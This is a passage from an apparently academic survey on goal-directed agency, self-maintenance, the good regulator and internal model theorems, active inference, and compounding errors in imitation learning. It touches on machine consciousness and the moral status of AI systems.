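Goals are also nested. A party guest who finds no ginger ale in the fridge might try the pantry, then a shop, then a café. Each failure changes the means but not the higher goal, and if every source fails, the guest might settle for iced tea. Goal-directed behaviour must start in relation to the goal and be able to adjust to disturbances or find another route. It must also end appropriately. After success, the agent moves on to something that makes sense given what it has achieved. After failure, it tries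 again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or gives up and turns to something else. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever does not meet this condition for ending.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants make at between 8 and 12 months. An infant finds a toy several times at place A, then watches an adult hide it at place B. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is pursuing the toy but makes a mistake because a habit of going to A conflicts with a short-lived memory of B. They cite experiments in which infants changed course when the hiding place moved, and looked at the people around them after a failed search. Infants also do better when they stand for the search at B, as one would expect if part of the problem is a habit tied to sitting. The example is better as an illustration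 than as a test, because Barandiaran and Rama found no study of obstacles in this task and little published evidence of what infants do immediately after failing.

Their criteria suggest measurements. An experimenter can move the toy, block the way to it or let the search fail, and record what the infant does next. But these measurements would not test the claim that the infant's goals serve a self-maintaining web of habits. To test that, an experimenter would have to suppress one habit and see whether the habits that supposedly depend on it weaken.

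Barandiaran and Rama also propose 1/f noise in a long series of repeated actions as a statistical sign of goal-directed behaviour. In 1/f noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, and halving the frequency doubles the power. Ordinary electronic components produce 1/f noise too, so it is weak evidence of agency.

### Two kinds of self-organisation

Horibe and Suzuki draw a distinction meant to apply to machines as well as organisms. In *structural* self-organisation, a system develops patterns or internal variables under external constraints. In *teleological* self-organisation, the system generates the constraints itself as it maintains itself.

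Both can involve the same kind of loop, in which a system compresses many small events into a summary variable that then limits what its parts do. In a bacterium, the level of a signalling protein summarises the state of thousands of receptors and controls the motors that turn its flagella. Horibe and Suzuki add two gaps, one between the state the system anticipates and the state it reaches, and another between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them.

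By these standards, a Watt governor has a loop but does not compress information. Large language models do both, but Horibe and Suzuki say they are not agents, because their training fits them to objectives set by people. Bacteria qualify as minimal agents, and humans as agents in the fullest sense.

Some of this can be measured. *Effective information* can show whether a summary variable has a clearer effect on what happens next than the detailed state does. *Dynamical independence* tests whether the variable's own past predicts its future as well as a full description of the parts would. These measures could show that a system compresses information and uses the result, but not whether its organisation is structural or teleological. That depends on where the constraints came from, and a trained network and a bacterium could get the same scores. An observer's perfect model would not settle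 the question either, since Horibe and Suzuki allow that such a model might match a living system exactly. They offer a conceptual framework, with no simulation or data of their own.

The biological evidence Horibe and Suzuki cite raises a further problem. *E. coli* turns down genes for respiration when it gets warmer, apparently because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this association, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the system can reorganise its own dynamics. But no individual bacterium had to reorganise anything, since natural selection could favour those with a weaker response. If selection can shape a bacterium without making its goals external, the claim that training makes a system's goals external requires a relevant difference between training and selection. The usual reply is that a trainer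 has an objective in mind and evolution does not. A better reply is that the bacterium has to maintain itself now, whatever shaped it. That reply depends on closure and precariousness, which these measures do not detect.

### Flames, hurricanes and robots

A candle flame is a problem for any theory that relies on self-maintenance alone. The flame is precarious and helps to maintain the conditions it depends on, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns and draws in fresh air. A flame that is too small goes out, while a larger one settles at a steady size, so the equation for the cell could also roughly describe a flame.

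A hurricane goes further, because it builds much of its own structure. Water vapour condenses and releases heat, which drives the winds that draw more vapour from the sea. Yet a hurricane doesn't steer away from land, where it will weaken. If it moves slowly, it can stir up cold water from below and cut off its own supply of heat.

Vernon and colleagues describe Mark Bickhard's distinction, which separates these cases from a bacterium. A *self-maintenant* system contributes to the conditions that keep it going. A *recursively* self-maintenant system can also switch between ways of maintaining itself as conditions change. The flame has only one way to burn, whereas the bacterium keeps swimming while conditions improve and changes direction when they don't.

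Adaptivity excludes flames and hurricanes for much the same reason, but it does so by requiring the system to detect a change and counteract it, which is the kind of regulation the cyberneticians described. Self-maintenance may explain why an outcome matters to a system, but distinguishing an organism from a storm still requires something like feedback.

Robots have the opposite problem. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that could return to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They acted before the danger became irreversible, as adaptivity requires. In Vernon and colleagues' terms, they had some *behavioural autonomy*, the ability to cope with their surroundings without help, but no *constitutive autonomy*, which comes from the processes that keep a system in existence. A tortoise's existence did not depend on its activity, since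 one with a flat battery stopped moving but could still be recharged much later.

This difference is not absolute, because laboratories can keep bacteria frozen for years, with their chemistry almost at a standstill, and then revive them. If a robot has nothing at stake because it is easy to revive, a frozen bacterium should have nothing at stake either. A defender of the theory can reply that an active cell falls apart quickly without constant repair and an idle robot does not. But then precariousness depends on how fast the parts decay, and an engineer could meet the condition with a robot whose parts wore out within days and that had to make its own replacements. So the theory excludes Walter's tortoises, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could never have purposes of its own.

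### Acting against survival

If an organism's basic purpose is to maintain itself, behaviour that kills it looks like a failure, even when the organism is working normally. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies. Some strains of *E. coli* carry defences that kill or disable an infected cell before the virus in it can multiply, which protects nearby relatives. Selected-effect accounts of function explain both cases easily, because the relatives carry copies of the same genes.

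Defenders of the self-maintenance account can look for a larger self-maintaining system. This is plausible for a bee colony, whose members build the nest, keep it warm and feed one another, but less so for bacteria that happen to be neighbours. Reproduction poses a similar difficulty, since a salmon that dies after spawning has used up its own body to produce offspring.

A hunger strike may benefit neither the striker's body nor their genes. Barandiaran and Rama's theory explains this case better, because the striker may be preserving the commitments and habits that make up a way of life, but death ends those too. If starving to death counts as preserving an identity, any fatal act could count as preserving some identity, and no case could prove the theory wrong.

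A more defensible version is that only self-maintaining beings can have goals of their own, but those goals need not serve self-maintenance. This allows for the hunger striker. However, self-maintenance was introduced to explain which outcomes are good for an agent, and in this version it no longer does. This version also conflicts with Barandiaran and Rama's hierarchy, whose highest goal is the self-maintenance of behaviour.

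### Norms or only persistence

The equation for the cell shows why critics doubt that self-maintenance produces norms at all. With a food supply of 2.5, there are two attractors, 2 and 0. Nothing in the equation makes the move towards 2 a success or the move towards 0 a failure. A theorist who describes them that way has already assumed that it is better for the cell to exist.

Defenders point out that at 2 the cell's processes sustain one another, whereas at 0 no processes are left. The heart's pumping also supports the heart itself, so a failing heart undermines its own existence. This difference is real, and a ball at the bottom of a bowl has nothing like it. But it supports only the conditional claim that the cell needs food if it is to continue. A flame needs wax in the same sense, and few people think that a flame ought to go on burning.

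Barrett, a critic of this turn in enactive theory, asks whether it restores genuine teleology to biology or just explains the appearance of teleology in a more sophisticated way. Barrett also asks whether norms that only rule things out are enough. The need to survive rules out poison, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two equally nourishing foods. Degrees of adaptivity help only when one option leaves the organism further from danger.

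Weber and Varela follow Jonas in arguing that people know from experience what it is to want to go on living, and can recognise the same striving in other organisms, even in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Critics call this anthropomorphism. Experience is good evidence that people have purposes, but bacteria can't report any experience, and their receptors and motors explain their swimming without it. Relying on experience also limits what anyone can infer about machines. If experience is the reason for thinking that metabolism involves value, then a computer's lack of metabolism isn't independent evidence that it lacks experience.

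Self-maintenance provides a standard that doesn't depend on an observer's choice, since some conditions help a cell survive and others destroy it. The existence of this standard doesn't settle whether the cell cares about meeting it, or whether anyone else should.

### Machine consciousness and moral status

Even supporters of the link between life and mind disagree about how much of life is conscious. In *Life and mind*, the philosopher Thompson (2004) connected autopoiesis to Varela's programme for studying experience and the brain together. But in *Mind in life*, Thompson (2007) thought it unlikely that a single cell has subjective experience, because experience seems to require a nervous system as well as life.

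In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) argues that it may nevertheless be necessary. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks they underlie emotion and the sense of being a self. Regulation continues down to single cells, including neurons, which, unlike computers, constantly rebuild themselves. One proposal is that neurons sometimes fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth concludes that in a living system there may be no clean division between what the brain does and what it is made of.

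A computer could simulate all this, but Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulated brain would be certain to be conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness. Rubin and colleagues similarly argue that no algorithm can fully capture organisational closure, although computers can simulate aspects of living things. The point about simulation is reasonable, but it applies to rainstorms as much as to organisms, and it leaves open whether consciousness is more like rain, which a computer can only simulate, or more like arithmetic, which a computer performs.

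Seth's argument is weakest where it moves from how human experience arose to what all experience requires. Bodily regulation may well shape human emotion, and neurons may fire partly for their own upkeep, but neither shows that a system without a metabolism would feel nothing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that it isn't always clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on current trajectories, and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, but he does not claim to have proved them impossible.

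In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the opposite working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. Two of these concern the action–perception loop. A system meets the *agency* indicator if it learns from feedback and chooses outputs to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly to competing goals. It meets the *embodiment* indicator if it models how its outputs affect later inputs and uses that model in perception or control. Neither requires a metabolism or even a physical body, so a software agent in a virtual world could meet both. For Butlin and colleagues, that would make the agent somewhat more likely to be conscious. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on self-production could accept every observation about the agent without drawing that conclusion.

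The same disagreement affects views about the moral status of AI. If only self-maintaining systems have anything at stake, then switching off an AI system cannot harm it, however well it pursues goals or pleads for its interests. Horibe and Suzuki consider it anthropomorphism to attribute such inner dynamics to language models. By contrast, Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that either consciousness or sufficiently robust agency might give an AI system moral status.

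Self-maintenance is also a doubtful basis for moral status because it includes so much. Bacteria maintain themselves, yet hardly anyone thinks that boiling a pan of pond water wrongs the bacteria in it. Most people would want some reason to believe that a being can suffer or enjoy its life before granting it moral status, and a metabolism alone does not provide one. A self-producing cell built from scratch in a laboratory would have the same claim to moral concern as a bacterium, which most people think is very small or none at all.

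## Whether a controller needs a model of what it controls

In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again whenever it needs to has little use for an internal copy of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby's cybernetics paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to contradict this. It claims to prove that successful control requires a model, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment. Mathematicians have since proved several related theorems, which differ mainly in their definition of a model.

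### What Conant and Ashby proved

Suppose a system can be in any of several states, S, which occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state with an event R, perhaps choosing at random, and the state and the response together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are:

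H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are related to the system's states by a mapping, so that it gives one definite response to each state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the proof with an example that has three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome A, and in the third it tosses a coin between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. A then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to A, the entropy would be zero. Shifting probability towards an outcome that is already more likely always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. It could still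 toss a coin between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity and exclude it by limiting the theorem to the simplest optimal regulator.

Few people would call such a mapping a model, because it may send every state to the same response. In a perfectly insulated room, for example, the best heater gives the same output whatever the weather, and this satisfies the theorem. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 177°C would score very well on it. The theorem doesn't support the reading in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) that good regulation involves a one-to-one match between the states of regulator and system.

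Conant and Ashby made a better argument for models than their theorem when they discussed feedback. They considered it "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. When icy air blows past a cow, for example, nerves in the skin sense the cold, and the temperature in the cow's brain rises without falling first. Feedback from blood temperature is only a backup. A regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance has to act according to the effect that cause will have, which comes closer to needing a model. This argument applies only to regulators of that kind, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

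### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) points out that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. He first changes the setup so that the regulator sees only some evidence about the state. The evidence then affects the best response only by changing how probable each possible state is. But the regulator need not calculate these probabilities, because a fixed table of responses could do just as well.

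The full repair adds a delay between observation and decision. Suppose someone looks at the evening sky and must make a decision the next morning with no further evidence about the weather. If they only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, and it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, they need to remember only "take it" or "leave it". But if they may also be offered a bet on rain at any odds, they need to remember the probability itself to choose well in every case. Chances of 40 and 60 per cent, for example, both justify the umbrella but lead to opposite choices on an even-money bet.

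Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Some information arrives early and has to be stored until more arrives.
3. The regulator stores as little as it can.
4. The later information can select so many different decisions that any two different sets of probabilities would sometimes call for different choices.

The regulator must then store something that corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the early information. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

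These conditions also show when a loop can do without a model. A thermostat always faces the same decision and can read its sensor at any time, so it doesn't need to store anything. Beer and Williams's simulated agent was partly in the umbrella carrier's position, because it had to remember the size of one falling object until a second one arrived. Brooks's slogan therefore holds when the agent can still observe the world, but not when the evidence has gone and the agent doesn't yet know what it will need.

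### The internal model principle

In control engineering, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established a stronger result for linear systems in the 1970s. If a controller reduces the lasting error to exactly zero, and still does so when the properties of the equipment change a little, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the outside signals it has to deal with.

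The proportional thermostat with a gain of 1 kilowatt per degree left the room at 17.5°C instead of 20°C. Its heating is proportional to the error, so without an error it would produce no heat at all. The output of Kennaway's accumulating controller, which engineers call an *integral* controller, instead keeps changing until the error has gone:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

The controller's output can settle at any value, so the controller holds the room at exactly 20°C with 3 kilowatts of heat when it is 5°C outside and with 5 kilowatts when it is −5°C.

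The internal model here is the equation dD/dt = 0, which describes any constant disturbance D. Feedback adjusts the controller's output until it cancels the disturbance. Once the error is zero, the output stays constant too, so it obeys the same equation. To cancel a disturbance that changes over time, the controller needs a mechanism that can generate the same pattern of change.

| Outside temperature | Equation that generates it | What the controller must contain |
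|---|---|---|
| Constant | dD/dt = 0 | One integrator |
| Rising or falling steadily | d²D/dt² = 0 | Two integrators in series |
| Constant plus a daily cycle | d³D/dt³ = −ω² dD/dt | An integrator and a 24-hour oscillator |

A controller whose generator is too simple for the disturbance always leaves some error. Suppose each kilowatt warms the room by 5 degrees, and a single integrator raises the heating by 0.4 kilowatts per hour for each degree the room is too cold. If the outside temperature falls by 1 degree an hour, the room stays half a degree too cold for as long as the fall continues.

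The copy models the weather, not the room. The designer has to know that more heating makes the room warmer, and roughly how quickly, to choose a value of k that keeps the loop stable. But the controller itself needs no description of the walls or the furniture. So the principle shows only that perfect control requires a model of the disturbances, not that a controller must model what it controls.

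Imperfect control doesn't require an internal model, since a high loop gain makes the error small without one. Wonham (2018) notes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that adding an internal model removes the error completely and needs only a moderate gain. Without the principle's condition about changes in the equipment, the open-loop heater would be a counterexample, since it can hold the room at exactly 20°C without a model on the day its setting was chosen for.

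Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a general version of the principle and separate its four assumptions:

1. The environment affects the controller and the thing controlled, but neither of them affects the environment.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. On target, the controller's state changes without any further influence from the thing it controls.
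4. Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

They find the last assumption hard to justify. Without it, the controller models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone. They also point out that many good controllers break the third assumption. For example, the thermostat has to keep responding if random noise keeps pushing the room's temperature towards the edge of an acceptable range.

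Baltieri and colleagues then show that any model of this kind can also be read as a set of Bayesian beliefs, in which each state of the controller stands for the set of outside states compatible with it. In the integral thermostat, steady heating of 3 kilowatts would amount to the belief that it is 5°C outside. However, the controller never uses observations to revise such beliefs, because once on target it no longer responds to what it senses. All of the learning happens earlier, while feedback is bringing the heating to 3 kilowatts, and the model covers only what follows.

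### Beliefs attributed by an observer

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers every good regulator, including very simple ones, by changing what it means to have a model. The agent and environment are deterministic and change in steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once it is in one of them.

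An on–off thermostat can illustrate the theorem. Suppose the room warms by 1°C per step when the heating is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and leaves it unchanged at 20°C. The system then keeps cycling through four combined states of heating and temperature: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C.

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs change consistently. For example, someone who believed the room was at 19°C or 20°C, turned on the heating and then read 21°C would conclude that it was at 21°C, which "off" includes. Under this interpretation, the thermostat can forget some of what it has learned, but it cannot rule out the actual temperature.

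Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way and every possibility allowed by those beliefs meets the goal. Their theorem needs none of the extra assumptions behind the internal model principle, but it is weaker as a result. It covers a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, but also a doorstop, which regulates a door and has only one state, so its single "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial. They also hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

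The theorem therefore can't refute Brooks, because any of his robots that regulates something can be described as having a model. But it does undermine the idea that loops and models are competing explanations. Given the loop and the goal, the agent's beliefs follow from how its states correlate with those of its surroundings.

A loop can also reduce how much there is to model. The on–off thermostat keeps the room to three temperatures, so predicting the room under its control is much easier than predicting it under any possible heating. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. The full predictive model of their environment has infinitely many states, but a finite model is enough for the situations that arise under a particular controller.

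### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dismiss Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence of modelling and prove a more demanding result. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They show that anyone who can observe a sufficiently capable agent's choices can work out these probabilities without looking inside it.

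The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of steps to complete in order, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

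Suppose a stuck door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a researcher wants to recover this number from an agent's choices. The researcher tells the agent to push the door 100 times and to aim for it to open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. A good agent chooses "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 90" when k is 90. A perfect agent switches at 70, which reveals the probability.

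A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate of a probability P:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.007 for 10,001 steps. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. With 101 steps and a true probability of 0.001, it could be almost five times the probability, so an agent can be very capable without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

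Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on recordings of random behaviour, and longer recordings produced agents that could handle longer goals. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict.

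This is a problem for the claim that loops can replace models. An agent can learn from feedback that its present plan is failing, but the agent in the example has to choose between two plans before trying either. However, Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals concerning the next state. The theorem does not cover the thermostat either, which has a single standing goal. And the theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan, since the choices in a table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information.

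*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments the agent can't fully observe. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The extension to hidden states implies, oddly, that even an agent that can't tell any two states apart must know how they lead to one another. This is because the goals refer to the real states and there is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the right place. Its only intelligent act is the initial bet. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In perceptual control theory, an organism's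 goals do refer to what it perceives. The theorem therefore counts more against Brooks's position than against Powers's, at least until someone works out how much of the world an agent with perceptual goals has to know.

### Free energy, perception and action

Active inference keeps the loop and makes a model central to it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it from the idea that the brain predicts its sensory input. The theory is that perception and action both reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

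F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, s)]

Here s is the sensory input and x is its hidden cause. The agent's current beliefs about the cause are q(x). Its model, p(x, s), gives the probability of each combination of cause and input, and E_q means the average over the agent's beliefs. The formula can be rewritten as

F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)] − ln p(s)

The KL term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those that Bayes' rule would give, and is never negative. The other term, −ln p(s), is called surprise, and is large when the input is improbable under the model. Perception reduces the KL term by changing the beliefs, while action can reduce surprise by changing the input.

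Suppose an animal's model gives it a 90 per cent chance of being warm, and its temperature sense is right 80 per cent of the time. One day that sense indicates cold.

| Stage | Belief that it is cold | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| The senses report cold, but beliefs haven't changed | 10% | 1.47 |
| Perception updates the beliefs | 31% | 1.35 |
| The animal moves, its senses report warmth, and it updates again | 3% | 0.30 |

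Perception helps only a little, because the report was improbable under the model. Action helps much more. The animal expected to be warm and acted to make that expectation come true, without a separate goal of being warm. In active inference, goals are expected observations. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (Badcock and Davey, 2024) describes living things as sustaining "self-fulfilling action–perception cycles" that keep them within the limited range of states normal for their kind.

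### A thermostat derived from free energy

With Gaussian probabilities, this theory produces a familiar controller. Suppose the model expects the true temperature to be near R, with variance v_R, and expects the sensed temperature P to be near the true one, with variance v_P. If m is the agent's best estimate of the true temperature, then, apart from a constant,

F = (P − m)²/(2v_P) + (m − R)²/(2v_R)

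Perception chooses the m that makes F smallest:

m = (v_R P + v_P R)/(v_P + v_R)

Putting this back into the formula leaves

F = (P − R)²/(2(v_P + v_R))

Now let P = O + D, as in Kennaway's simulation, and let the output move downhill on F at a speed set by a constant c:

dO/dt = −c dF/dO = c(R − P)/(v_P + v_R)

With k = c/(v_P + v_R), this is dO/dt = k(R − P), the integral controller. The reference value is now an expectation, and the gain depends on the uncertainty in the model, so an agent with precise expectations and reliable senses corrects errors quickly. Baltieri and Christopher Buckley showed in 2019 that active inference can also produce the PID controllers used in industry, which add terms for the present error and its rate of change.

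Since the equations are identical, no experiment on the behaviour of this loop could show whether it minimises free energy or simply has a reference value. The two descriptions differ in the internal states they attribute to the system. On the free-energy description, if the sensed temperature is 17°C, the expected one is 20°C and the variances are equal, the agent's best estimate is 18.5°C. The agent must believe that it is warmer than its senses indicate in order to act, whereas a thermostat with a reference value can act without this mistaken belief.

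The loop also assumes that raising the output raises the perception, an assumption that isn't in the free-energy formula for P and R. If this were wrong, action would drive the temperature away from 20°C. A loop this simple would work just as well without the rest of the model. Active inference is more useful when an agent has to plan. The agent then scores each possible plan by its *expected free energy*, which is lower if the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations and if the agent is likely to learn something from it.

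### The dark room and other objections

Friston and others answer the objection that an agent avoiding surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. They argue that surprise depends on the agent's model, so an animal whose model includes regular meals, light and company would find the room more and more surprising. If the model is Gaussian and the agent expects 20°C, a steady 5°C remains improbable under the model for as long as it lasts, even though it is perfectly predictable in the ordinary sense. Expected free energy provides a second reply because it favours actions that provide information, such as turning on the light.

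The first reply works only if the agent can't learn to expect the dark. After a month at 5°C, an agent that updated all its expectations from experience would expect 5°C and would stop being surprised without having acted. So some expectations must not be updated from experience, and these act as goals.

That leads to the complaint that theorists put the goals in by hand. Badcock and Davey answer that natural selection favoured organisms that expected the conditions in which they could survive. This is reasonable for body temperature, but a supporter of reference values would give the same answer, so active inference explains where purposes come from no better. In an artificial agent, the designer usually does specify the goals.

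Treating goals as expectations also blurs the difference between expecting and wanting, which people easily tell apart. A patient can expect bad news from a doctor and still want good news. Many recent models deal with this by giving the agent a set of preferred observations separate from its beliefs about what will happen. This solves the problem but brings back the distinction between belief and desire that the theory seemed to remove.

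Critics also object that the free energy principle can't be proved wrong, since a theorist can choose a model that makes almost any behaviour look as if it reduces free energy. Friston accepts that the principle is mathematics and can't be falsified, and says experiments test particular theories about how brains carry it out. This defence is fair, but it means a successful experiment supports the particular theory rather than the principle. For a good test, researchers have to specify the agent's model first and then use it to predict something new.

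### Cultured neurons and a game-playing agent

Takuya Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, attempted such a test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew rat cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of these. Two hidden signals switched on and off at random and controlled the stimulation. Sixteen of the 32 electrodes followed the first signal 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the other 16 did the reverse. Each culture received 256 rounds of stimulation in each of 100 sessions.

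Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one hidden signal and some mainly to the other, although no single electrode carried either signal cleanly. The researchers fitted a model to the first 10 sessions, then predicted how the connections would change in the remaining sessions by assuming that the changes would reduce free energy. The predictions matched the later changes well. Drugs that raised or lowered the neurons' excitability disrupted their separation of the signals, as the theory would predict if excitability encodes prior beliefs.

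Predicting 90 sessions from 10 is more impressive than fitting a model to all 100. But Isomura and colleagues had already shown that a standard type of neural network, with ordinary rules for strengthening connections, reduces free energy automatically. The result therefore also fits the simpler claim that the neurons followed those rules. The neurons' activity also had no effect on the stimulation they received, so the experiment tests only perception and provides no evidence that living neurons act to make their expectations come true.

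AXIOM, a game-playing agent that Conor Heins and colleagues described in 2025, divides the screen into objects, learns how they move and interact, and chooses actions by their expected free energy, with points in the game as the preferred observations. The researchers tested it on ten simple arcade-style games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. In every game, it scored at least as well as DreamerV3 and BBF, two strong reinforcement-learning systems. It used 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 420 million for DreamerV3 and 6.5 million for BBF.

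This is good evidence that an agent built on active inference can learn quickly from its own actions, but weaker evidence that active inference is the reason. AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of separate objects that mostly move in simple ways. That assumption suits games made of plain coloured shapes, and AXIOM's developers designed the games themselves. DreamerV3 also learns a world model and uses it to plan, but without the built-in objects. To find out how much the free-energy part contributes, researchers would need to give a conventional reward-seeking planner the same object-based model and compare it with AXIOM, ideally on games someone else designed.

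## What changes when an AI system's outputs return as inputs

AXIOM and DreamerV3 learn from the results of their own moves. Most of the best-known AI systems start by learning from recordings they had no part in producing, such as text, video or logs of people driving. Once such a system is in use, though, its outputs begin to affect its later inputs. Current AI contains at least four such loops.

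| Loop | What the system puts out | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | The next word or part of a word | The same word, added to the text so far |
| Training by reinforcement | An attempt at a task | A reward, which adjusts the system itself |
| Tool use | A command, such as a search or a program to run | The result of the command |
| Robot control | A movement | New camera images and sensor readings |

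A language model writing an essay forms a closed loop with its own text, which nothing outside can disturb or correct. Reinforcement learning works across many attempts and stops when training stops. When a system uses tools or controls a robot, the world responds during the task. Delay matters much more for a robot, because a computer will usually wait for the next command but a tipping cup won't.

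### Imitation errors that compound

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose it would choose differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. If its mistakes had no effect on later situations, it would make εT mistakes on average in a task of T steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when mistakes do affect later situations, the expected number can grow as εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

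In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the first step and no risk afterwards. If that mistake takes the system somewhere the expert never went, all 100 steps can go wrong, making the expected number of mistakes as high as 10. If the risk is the same at every step and the first mistake still makes every later step wrong, the expected number is about 4.9.

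Good drivers rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting back to it. Similarly, the workings of Kennaway's simulated controller were hard to see because successful control leaves little error to learn from.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

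1. Train the system on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake adds no more than two steps' worth of cost, the bound in the example falls to 0.2. If the road runs along a cliff, recovery may be impossible, and practising it is then no use. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10.

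More recent theory shows that how badly errors compound depends on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that compounding is milder when a system chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as buttons to press, and that changing the training objective may remove the penalty for longer tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and joint movements do, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't help. At 10 per cent growth per step, a 1-millimetre error would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

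These are worst cases, and the 2025 work on action chunking analyses two ways to avoid them. One is to collect demonstrations that deliberately go beyond the expert's usual path. The other, action chunking, has the robot carry out several planned movements before it looks again. A poorly trained system can respond to a small error in a way that makes it larger, so a short period without feedback can improve control if the robot's own mechanics let small errors die away.

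### A language model's record of its own mistakes

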